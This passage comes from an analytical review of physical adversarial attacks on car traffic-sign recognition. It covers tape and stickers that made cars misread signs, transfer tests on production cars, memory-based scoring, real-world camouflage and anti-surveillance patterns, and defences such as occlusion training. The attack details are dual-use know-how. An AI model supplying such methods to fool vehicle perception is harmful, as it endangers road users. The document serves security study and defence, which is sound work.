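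The other early demonstration, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), involved a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. McAfee's researchers had started with stop signs and their own classifier. They switched to speed-limit signs because, they said, modern cars did not yet rely on stop signs for functions such as braking.

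Four computer-generated stickers on a "35" sign made the Mobileye camera read it as 85. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers, and the camera still misread the sign when the only change was a two-inch piece of black tape extending the middle bar of the 3. If the driver then double-tapped a lever to turn on cruise control, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

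McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of its findings in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye replied that newer versions of its camera could handle such signs. In what McAfee calls very limited testing, the attack failed on a 2020 car with the latest version. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras. Tesla did not respond when Fortune (2020) asked for comment.

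Mobileye also argued that a person could have misread the sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. McAfee's researchers say that many people who saw it didn't realise anyone had altered it. Both claims can be true, since a driver who reads the sign as 85 wouldn't notice the tape. Someone could discover this effect of the tape by trial and error, without computing a perturbation. The research on computed stickers mattered mainly because it led the team to look for this kind of weakness.

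In both demonstrations the car itself moved wrongly, which supports premise 3 more directly than a wrong reading on a display would. But they cover only one carmaker and old hardware. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports an appearing attack on another commercial product, in which a road sign projected from a drone made a Mobileye 630 PRO unit issue a false notification.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

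An attack that works on one car may not work on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested several published attacks on several cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The team, which included the researchers who developed SysAdv, presented the results at a security conference in February 2025.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which models they tested, only that the four come from this list: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and Car 2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

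The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: SIB, FTE and the detector version of RP2. They found no released code for these attacks, so they rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the original target models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better, scoring 84.5% compared with the original's 60.5%.

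The cars' networks were secret, so Wang and colleagues had to use transfer attacks. They computed each attack against two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six sticker patterns for each type of sign. They tested the six patterns on five functions and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car could detect a clean one, and the car drove at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or just as it passes a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars display a new limit only where it takes effect.

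| Attack | Substitute model | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

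Two combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had the best published rate, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported a success on an unnamed commercial car.

The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are only roughly comparable, because the earlier studies mostly counted frames of video, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. The 6.67% figure also doesn't measure the risk to any particular car, because an attacker who can test several patterns will use the one that works. Only two of the cars recognise stop signs, and two of the six patterns worked every time on one of them. All six failed against the same car's speed-limit function.

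Wang and colleagues don't know why Car 2 was so easy to fool. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or used an older kind of network, but they can't check without access to the software. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer. The paper does not name the car, so its owners can't find out that it is affected, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same model.

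Three runs per combination are also few. An attack that works on 60% of approaches has about a 6% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues think more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign during each approach. They also stopped at three because testing one car already took over two hours, and the light would have changed during a much longer session.

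They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure seems too high for a minimum, because they count the sales of all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assume that every car of a brand behaves like the model they drove.

Maps can't explain the failed attacks, because no map contains a temporary sign on the roof of a car park. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the brands they tested use maps for this purpose.

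### Spatial memorization

While investigating why most attacks failed, the team found that some cars kept a sign in memory for much longer than expected. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had been and watched the dashboard.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, the longest delay tested. On Car 2, the stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed the spot where the sign had been. Speed limits appeared on the display as the cars passed the spot, although the sign was gone. Car 1 did not keep the stop sign in memory for even 20 seconds.

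The car stores a sign's type and location, and deletes the record when it has passed that location, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The trackers in research software, by contrast, discard an object within a few seconds.

Because the car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, stickers meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs only one detection. A defence therefore has to work only once during the approach to defeat a hiding attack, but every time to defeat an attack that makes a false sign appear.

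Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization is one major reason for the attacks' low success rate on the cars. Their results for individual cars fit this explanation poorly. Every attack on Car 1 failed, although it does not memorize stop signs. Car 2 does memorize them, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. Memorization can still make hiding attacks harder, but differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, and four cars are too few to separate the two effects.

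### Scoring a whole approach

An attack's average success rate over video frames is a poor guide to its effect on a car with this kind of memory. Suppose stickers never hide a sign in the first half of the approach and always hide it in the second half. Their average success rate is 50%, but the attack always fails because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it. An appearing attack with the same rates would always succeed.

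Wang and colleagues therefore propose two new measures. Let $d$ be the distance from which the model can detect a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. During the time $t$ the car travels $vt$ metres, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ segments in which it could memorise the sign. Researchers usually measure an attack over $n$ distance ranges, with a success rate $f^i$ in each. The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then

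$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{\text{HA}}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

and the chance of making the car memorise a false sign at least once is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{\text{AA}}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack. The exponent is the number of memory segments in each measured range.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A car can detect a sign from 45 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to memorise the sign, so there are nine segments of 5 metres each. Assume the segments are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment works in all nine with a probability of $0.9^9$, or about 39%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each segment works at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 61%.

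Independence is a strong assumption here too, since successive frames look alike. If the result were always the same in all nine segments, the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cars probably fall between these two cases, so the formulas tend to underestimate hiding attacks and overestimate appearing attacks.

Wang and colleagues prove that if hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rate in every range, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. When each range is one memory segment, this is because a hiding attack must work in every segment, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%.

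They then printed the attacks again, measured them outdoors against ordinary detectors and calculated the new scores. These are the results for hiding attacks on the models for which the attacks were designed, measured in six ranges between 0 and 30 metres:

| Attack | Average over all ranges | Lowest rate in any range | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
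| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

Because SysHA multiplies the rates, a low rate at one range is enough to give an attack a low score. When the team transferred the attacks to six other detectors, the average rate was 39.1% and the average SysHA was 12.6%. The SysHA figure is closer to the 6.67% they had found on the cars, which they take as support for the role of memory.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SysHA depends heavily on $t$. The tests on parked cars showed only that one second is long enough to memorise a sign, so Wang and colleagues averaged the score over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For RP2 at 35 mph over 30 metres, the formula gives about 20% if memorising takes one second and practically zero if it takes 0.05 seconds. The shortest value also assumes that each frame is independent of the next, and independence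 is least plausible between consecutive frames.

Another problem is that SysHA weights every part of the car's approach equally. If the car first detects a stop sign from 5 metres away, SysHA counts the attack as a failure because the sign appears on the dashboard, even though a car travelling at 30 mph could not stop in time. SysAdv's critical range is a better guide to whether a hiding attack is dangerous.

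The formula also shows why the low speed of the car-park tests matters. Suppose a hiding attack works 90% of the time in each segment, the car can detect the sign from 30 metres and the memory time is one second. At 5 mph, the approach lasts about 13 seconds and the attack succeeds 24% of the time. At 35 mph, the approach lasts about 2 seconds and the attack succeeds 82% of the time. Some of the 28 combinations that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road.

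The new scores change which attacks look dangerous. On the model they were designed for, the hiding version of SIB succeeds in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. But measured over a whole approach, the appearing version scores 87.6% and the hiding version 45.1%. When the attacks are transferred to other detectors, the appearing version scores 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%.

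Some refinements also matter less than their inventors thought. SIB proposed nesting a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, which raised its per-frame success rate from under 70% to over 80%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because even the simpler version almost always fooled the detector at some point.

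### A false sign on two production cars

The published sticker tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks, and the cars were consumer models with driver assistance, not robotaxis. But UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced the results as proof that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, and said the attacks could also make signs appear out of nowhere. The announcement quotes Wang as saying that spatial memorization makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The evidence that appearing attacks are easier came from the formulas and from ordinary detectors.

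In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported tests of appearing attacks on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. The study also introduced DiffSign and shares two researchers with the car-park study. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so the team mainly used a picture designed to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign. On the other car, they also tried a picture that imitated a "children crossing" sign. They had computed both pictures against YOLO v5, which makes this a transfer attack.

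The team placed the pictures in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over and be counted again in the next run. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This is what one would expect if a single detection is enough, but the contrast with 6.67% doesn't prove that memory is the cause. The two studies used different attacks, and probably different cars. DiffSign also works unusually well frame by frame. In outdoor tests with YOLO v5, its false speed limit fooled the detector in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night, so it would probably fool even a car without long-term memory.

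Its false stop sign was less reliable, with success rates of 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The DiffSign team expects a car's memory to make up for the misses at night, since some frames would still fool the detector. They didn't test this, as all the production-car drives were on a sunny afternoon. They acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign may not be representative, and don't report the cars' speeds.

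In both studies, a person read the result off a screen, and neither measured whether the car braked or changed speed. The DiffSign team warns that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. Whether that would happen depends on what the manufacturer has connected to the sign reader. In the 2016 Teslas that McAfee tested, a misread speed limit affected the car's speed only after the driver switched on cruise control.

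## Records of real attacks, and the attacker's easier choices

Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars described so far, and none intended to hurt anyone. Web searches covering two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the MITRE ATLAS case studies, turned up no case of someone outside research using a computed perturbation to make a vehicle crash. The searches did not cover the crash files of road-safety agencies, where a sticker attack might be recorded as an ordinary failure to stop.

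### What the databases contain

Several entries that look like attacks describe laboratory work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 159* covers Tencent's tests on a Tesla and lists Tesla drivers as the allegedly harmed party. The editors have since downgraded it to an "issue" because it doesn't meet their current criteria for an incident. The database also includes IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), a news article about the original stop-sign experiment.

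The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) has a similar problem. Under the heading "Notable Attack Incidents", it describes researchers fooling fraud detectors, spam filters and the image classifiers of self-driving cars, and adds that such attacks had not yet caused widespread financial loss.

MITRE, a US non-profit that manages research centres for the government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) states that real-world attacks are happening and gives the example of an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million. The criminals turned photographs of faces into video and used modified phones to feed it to the system in place of the camera's picture. This was not a physical adversarial example, because they never had to get a perturbation through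 a camera.

An early list of MITRE's cases, mirrored on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, has eleven entries. None involves a road sign, and only one is described as a physical adversarial attack. MITRE's security testers carried out that attack on a commercial face-identification service, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, classes it as an exercise.

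### Cones, tyres and paint

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was a real attack by people outside research, but it was plain obstruction, and the cars had not necessarily misread anything.

The tyres on Russian military aircraft are a closer match. They appeared around August 2023, and in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, treats Moore's remark as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching missiles and drones. The remark supports that explanation, but it isn't a report of any weapon missing its target.

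By June 2026 Russian trucks in Ukraine had black-and-white stripes or swirls, apparently to confuse drones that use AI to find targets. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that a model may not recognise a zebra-striped truck because its training data is unlikely to contain one (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). Nobody has published figures on whether the paint works. People can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one, and Newdick notes that the paint may not affect infrared cameras at all.

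Whether the tyres and paint count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues include any input that an attacker designs to make a model fail, so both would count if they work. But there is no sign that anyone computed the patterns against a particular model, as the stop-sign team did with RP2.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Humphreys expects this to happen with the trucks. He says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a classifier would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and restart the cycle. Repainting a truck is probably much cheaper than collecting those pictures.

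Retraining may also put civilians at risk. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

### Patterns against surveillance cameras

People have used computed patterns outside the laboratory, but mostly to protect privacy. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by appearance. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) reports that he had run about 31 million tests to develop the pattern. The camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car.

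This fully qualifies as a physical adversarial example, but the only evidence is a single public test at a hacking conference. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the same camera fails on an unwrapped Yaris, because such cameras make many mistakes without any attack. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Jalopnik also reports Swearingen's claim to have beaten 11 open-source algorithms. Published stickers transferred badly to production cars, so this claim doesn't support Jalopnik's inference that the patterns can fool police body cameras too.

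Anti-surveillance clothing uses several methods. Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* describes knitwear by Cap_able with AI-generated patterns, which the company says versions of YOLO have mistaken for animals. Urban Privacy prints fake faces on its shirts as decoys and has an experimental coat with infrared lights meant to overwhelm night-vision cameras. Researcher Jennifer Bell told The Guardian that nobody has independently tested such products in the real world. People who want to avoid Flock cameras also use simpler means, such as the physical barriers that Schappert (2026) mentions alongside AI-generated patterns in *Fighting Flock*.

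### Why not knock the sign over?

This record is consistent with an argument Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018, when they questioned whether someone who wanted self-driving cars to crash at a junction would bother with an adversarial stop sign. Designing one takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual network. The attacker could instead put a bag over the existing sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works at every distance and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

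They conclude more generally that if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing what matters for that system's security. In their examples, real attackers make large, obvious changes. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers design whole images from scratch.

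Part of the objection also applies without an attacker. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and no detector finds every sign. A car's designers must therefore build a control system that stays safe when the network misses a stop sign. Such a system should also protect the car against many hiding attacks. In the terms used earlier, Gilmer and colleagues are asking for resilience, and they doubt that robustness to tiny changes adds much to it.

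They also doubt that such robustness is worth having if the network then reads ordinary signs less well, which is a common side effect of robust training. Let $q$ be the share of signs that someone has attacked, $g$ the reduction in the error rate on those signs, and $e$ the increase in the error rate on all the others. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,e$$

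Suppose robust training removes every error on attacked signs ($g = 1$) but adds one error per 1,000 ordinary signs ($e = 0.001$). It does more good than harm only if attackers have altered more than about one sign in 1,000, and nobody believes they have altered that many. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker can choose a sign at a dangerous junction. If an error on an attacked sign were 100 times as likely to cause a crash, the threshold would fall to about one sign in 100,000.

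Most of this criticism targets defences against small, norm-bounded changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. That objection doesn't apply to the stop-sign work, because its stickers are plainly visible, but it would still be easier for an attacker to cover the sign with a bag.

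### How long would stickers stay up?

One reply is that people notice a missing sign and replace it, while stickers that look like vandalism may stay for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede the general point, since a less noticeable attack may last longer and leave the attacker better able to deny it. How much this is worth depends on three quantities:

$$N = \lambda\, T\, p$$

$N$ is the number of cars that miss the sign, $\lambda$ is the number of self-driving cars that pass per day, $T$ is the number of days until someone repairs the sign, and $p$ is the share of passing cars that the attack fools.

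In an invented example, 20 such cars pass a junction each day. If the council puts a fallen sign back after one day and every car misses it in the meantime, $N$ is 20. Stickers that fool one car in ten give an $N$ of 60 if they stay up for 30 days, but 10 if someone peels them off after five. No real figures exist for $T$ because the stop-sign team never tested whether passers-by notice the stickers. For an unknown car, $p$ could easily be zero, as it was for 28 of the 30 combinations in the car-park tests.

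A self-driving car that misses a stop sign doesn't necessarily crash. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink and Paper*, argues that attacks on stop signs have limited effect because the car still senses cross traffic and brakes. This doesn't always hold, since sensors can miss cars as well as signs. But the same argument applies whether the sign has stickers on it or has fallen, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer stickers.

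Stickers have an advantage over a bag because human drivers can still recognize the stop sign. An attacker who wanted to discredit a robotaxi company without endangering everyone at the junction might find stickers worth the effort.

### One pattern for a whole fleet

Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a pattern that fools one may fool all of them. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's work on the speed-limit signs, made this argument in a press report held in the AI Incident Database. He called a future fleet of connected cars "one of the most impactful and enticing attack surfaces out there".

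Shared software does make cars' errors more alike than those of human drivers, who rarely all misread the same sign. The argument is weaker when the attack is compared with knocking signs over. A fallen sign affects every passing car, whatever its maker, whereas the two patterns that worked in the car park fooled one of the four cars. The attacker has to visit each junction either way. Reusing a pattern avoids computing it again, but knocking signs over requires no computation.

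The argument is stronger for patterns that many cars could encounter without further effort from the attacker, such as a computed design on a lorry or in a widely displayed advertisement. However, the closest experiment, which used moving T-shirts in *Dynamic Deception*, produced results barely distinguishable from chance.

### False signs and T-shirts

Another reply is that knocking a sign over only removes it. To make a car stop where there is no sign, the attacker has to add something, and could do so discreetly with a picture that people don't recognise as a sign.

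An ordinary print can also mislead a driverless car. According to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, the content creator Jason Carr made Waymo's cars stop by wearing a shirt with a stop sign on it. Gilmer and colleagues had listed pedestrians in such shirts among the ordinary situations a self-driving car must handle, after they quickly searched the web and found many shops selling shirts with speed-limit signs.

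This reply mostly fails for stop signs. A computed picture such as DiffSign's is harder for people to recognise, but a man in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it doesn't arouse much suspicion either. The reply works better for false signals that can't be printed on a shirt, such as the altered shape that hid a traffic cone from both camera and LiDAR. Even then, someone who only wants to damage cars could leave a heavy object in the road at night.

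Attackers may need less expertise to target vehicles controlled by models that read text, since the commands in the CHAI tests sometimes worked even in plain black and white. Ismail considers these commands more alarming than altered signs because they may lead the model to ignore its other safety measures, but adds that they don't necessarily threaten the cars now on the road.

### Failures that needed no attacker

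Machine-vision systems also cause trouble when nobody attacks them. Jalopnik reports that the motoring journalist Joel Feder was detained because a camera wrongly flagged the car he was driving as stolen. It also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. The article attributes none of these errors to tampering.

Those cameras don't steer anything, but a driverless car can fail in the same way. It might drive into a stretch of road closed for construction. That mistake is dangerous even though nobody has altered a sign, and a network hardened against stickers would not prevent it. Gilmer and colleagues want designers to plan for natural failures like this.

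Defenders of attack research can reply that searching for worst cases also reveals accidental faults. Examples include the canoe that hid a car from a LiDAR detector and the University of Florida team's warning about fences and stereo cameras. Gilmer and colleagues themselves recommend work on naturally occurring changes, citing an experiment by Rosenfeld in which moving one object in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel others.

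The results of such a search depend on what the researcher allows it to vary. If it varies only the stickers on a sign, it will probably never produce a road closed for construction. A search over whole traffic scenes might, but that is a different kind of test and doesn't require printing a perturbation. This reply is the best of the four for premise 4 because it holds even if no attacker ever appears, but it supports a broader programme than testing stickers on signs.

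### Reading an empty record

The lack of known attacks gives some support to the view that attackers have easier choices. The stop-sign team published its method in 2017 and released its code, so people have had years to try it, but nobody is known to have hurt anyone with it.

A lack of recorded attacks is much weaker evidence about the future than about the past, because attackers don't strike at random or at a constant rate. They act when they have a motive and a method, and one successful attack may inspire others. Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars covers 300 million miles without meeting a sticker attack. If attacks did happen at random and at a constant rate, one could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one per 100 million miles, using the usual rule for zero events in a large sample, three divided by the sample size.

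The number of targets may also grow. In March 2025, when UC Irvine announced its tests on production cars, the computer scientist Alfred Chen said that Waymo was providing more than 150,000 rides a week and that the technology was becoming part of daily life. In most other cars, a driver can still correct a misread sign, as McAfee's driver did by braking, which leaves no crash to report.

Successful attacks may also be hard to recognise. The stickers are meant to pass for vandalism, and a car that ran a stickered stop sign would have a record of a missed detection, much like one caused by glare. To identify the cause, investigators would have to know that such attacks exist and examine the sign before somebody cleaned or replaced it. The databases also depend on someone reporting the case. MITRE, for instance, asks organisations to submit attacks to ATLAS, but a carmaker might prefer not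 to.

The war in Ukraine suggests how quickly people act when they have a strong motive. Ukraine began using the US-made Hornet drone, which can flag targets with AI, in the spring of 2026, and pictures of striped trucks were circulating by 1 June. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting to it. The Russians seem to have used ordinary paint, and there is no sign so far of a computed pattern.

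## Defence experiments: does studying physical attacks make models more robust?

Premise 4 is that people need knowledge of physical attacks to build learning algorithms that withstand them. The lack of recorded attacks doesn't show whether this is true, but researchers can test it directly by training one model with that knowledge and another without it, then attacking both.

### Choosing the allowed changes

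Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data and $\Delta$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, which developers estimate with an attack. The outer minimum corresponds to training, which adjusts the weights to keep this loss low on average.

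The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the basic iterative method, it takes many small steps, and it moves the result back into $\Delta$ whenever a step goes outside.

Researchers choose $\Delta$ before training starts, and knowledge of real attacks can inform that choice. Most have allowed only faint noise, with an $\epsilon$ of 8, for example. A white sticker on a red sign can change a pixel's green value by more than 200, so this training includes nothing like it. The network might still resist stickers if training on faint noise also makes it rely on more robust features of the sign.

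### Faint noise against glasses and stickers

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether studying physical attacks makes models more robust. They used Sharif and colleagues' patterned glasses and the RP2 stop-sign stickers to attack two standard defences: randomized smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, and adversarial training on faint noise.

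The glasses covered 6.5% of the picture, and the network had to tell ten celebrities apart. Without a defence, the network recognised 98.94% of ordinary photographs. The most robust noise-trained versions recognised fewer than 40% of the faces under a strong attack, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell below 70%. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

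Under the strongest attack, an undefended network classified stop signs correctly 25% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a network with noise training and 62.5% for one with smoothing.

To check whether the training had simply failed, the team attacked the same networks with the faint noise used in training. At $\epsilon = 8$, the best noise-trained sign network classified 86.76% of signs correctly, compared with 24.65% for the undefended one. The training had therefore worked against faint noise, but not against the physical attacks.

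### Training on an adversarial rectangle

Wu and colleagues noticed that glasses and stickers both cover part of the object, so they chose a different $\Delta$. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fills it with a strong pattern.

Running PGD at every possible position would take too long, so the program first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, measures the loss at each position and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs PGD inside the rectangle at that position. For a sign of 32 by 32 pixels and a step of two pixels, the search requires up to 256 runs of the network, one for each position.

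A faster version first calculates the gradient of the loss for the unaltered picture. For each possible rectangle $R$, it adds up the squared gradients of the pixels inside:

$$S(R) = \sum_{i \in R} (\nabla L_i)^2$$

A high score means that small changes at that position would strongly affect the loss. The program then tries the grey rectangle only at the ten highest-scoring positions.

For the signs, the most effective rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the picture. The table gives accuracy on a validation set of 16 kinds of sign and on 40 stop signs, which the team attacked with up to 1,000 optimisation steps:

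| Defence | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 steps | Stop signs, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Faint-noise training | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, fast search | 95.82% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

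Rectangle training also gave much better protection against the glasses. The team then tried a third attack, a square adversarial patch designed to make the network output a chosen label whatever the patch is stuck on. With a patch covering 10% of the picture, the rectangle-trained face network was right 97.83% of the time and the undefended one 41.21%. Noise training reduced accuracy against small patches, from 80.69% to 48.26% when the patch covered 5% of the picture.

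The protection only works up to a certain patch size. The face network was trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. Its accuracy was still 81.24% when the patch covered 20%, but fell to 24.19% when the patch covered 25%.

### How much knowledge the defence needed

This is good evidence for premise 4. The researchers used what they knew about physical attacks to revise the set of allowed changes, and accuracy under attack rose sharply. Training on single rectangles, without any glasses or RP2 stickers, was also enough for the network to resist several separate bars or a pair of frames.

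However, Wu and colleagues' work supports studying physical attacks only up to a point. They took one general idea from published attacks, that the attacker covers part of the object, and did the rest on a computer without printing anything. Defenders who already have that idea may learn little from testing another sticker unless it reveals a kind of change that the rectangle doesn't represent.

The tests were also easier than a real attacker would make them. In the tests, the attacker could recompute the pattern with full access to the hardened network, but the stickers stayed where the original RP2 team had put them after looking for weak spots in an undefended classifier. A real attacker would repeat that search on the hardened network and might find better places.

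All the attacks were digital. The team regards its results as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, which must also work after printing and from different viewpoints. That seems fair for these stickers, but a test on 40 cropped stop signs doesn't show how well a hardened network would perform in bad light or on a whole street scene. The 90.5% figure also comes from the best of several settings. With other rectangle shapes and numbers of PGD steps, the full-search version scored as low as 71%, which is still better than smoothing.

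The defence also raised the error rate across all types of unaltered sign from 1.3% to 7.5%, although the network still recognised every unaltered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues had doubted that such a trade-off was worthwhile. If the gain on stop signs, 65.5 percentage points, applied to every attacked sign, the hardened network would make fewer errors overall only if the share $q$ of attacked signs satisfied $0.655\,q > 0.062\,(1-q)$. That is more than about one sign in 12. For the fast-search version, the threshold is about one in 22. Attacked signs are far rarer than that on any road, so a carmaker would need a defence that reduces ordinary accuracy less, or a reason to think that errors on attacked signs are far more dangerous.

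### Patches on people

Detectors are harder to train in this way, because one picture may contain dozens of objects and the search for the worst position would have to cover all of them. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position. The program cuts the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise, at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, to the whole picture.

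They tested the method mainly on detecting people, with three attacks that hide whoever carries the pattern. One uses a square patch, one a repeating pattern over all the clothes, and one a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. The scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. All the attacks had full access to the defended detector, a Faster R-CNN:

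| Training | Square patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

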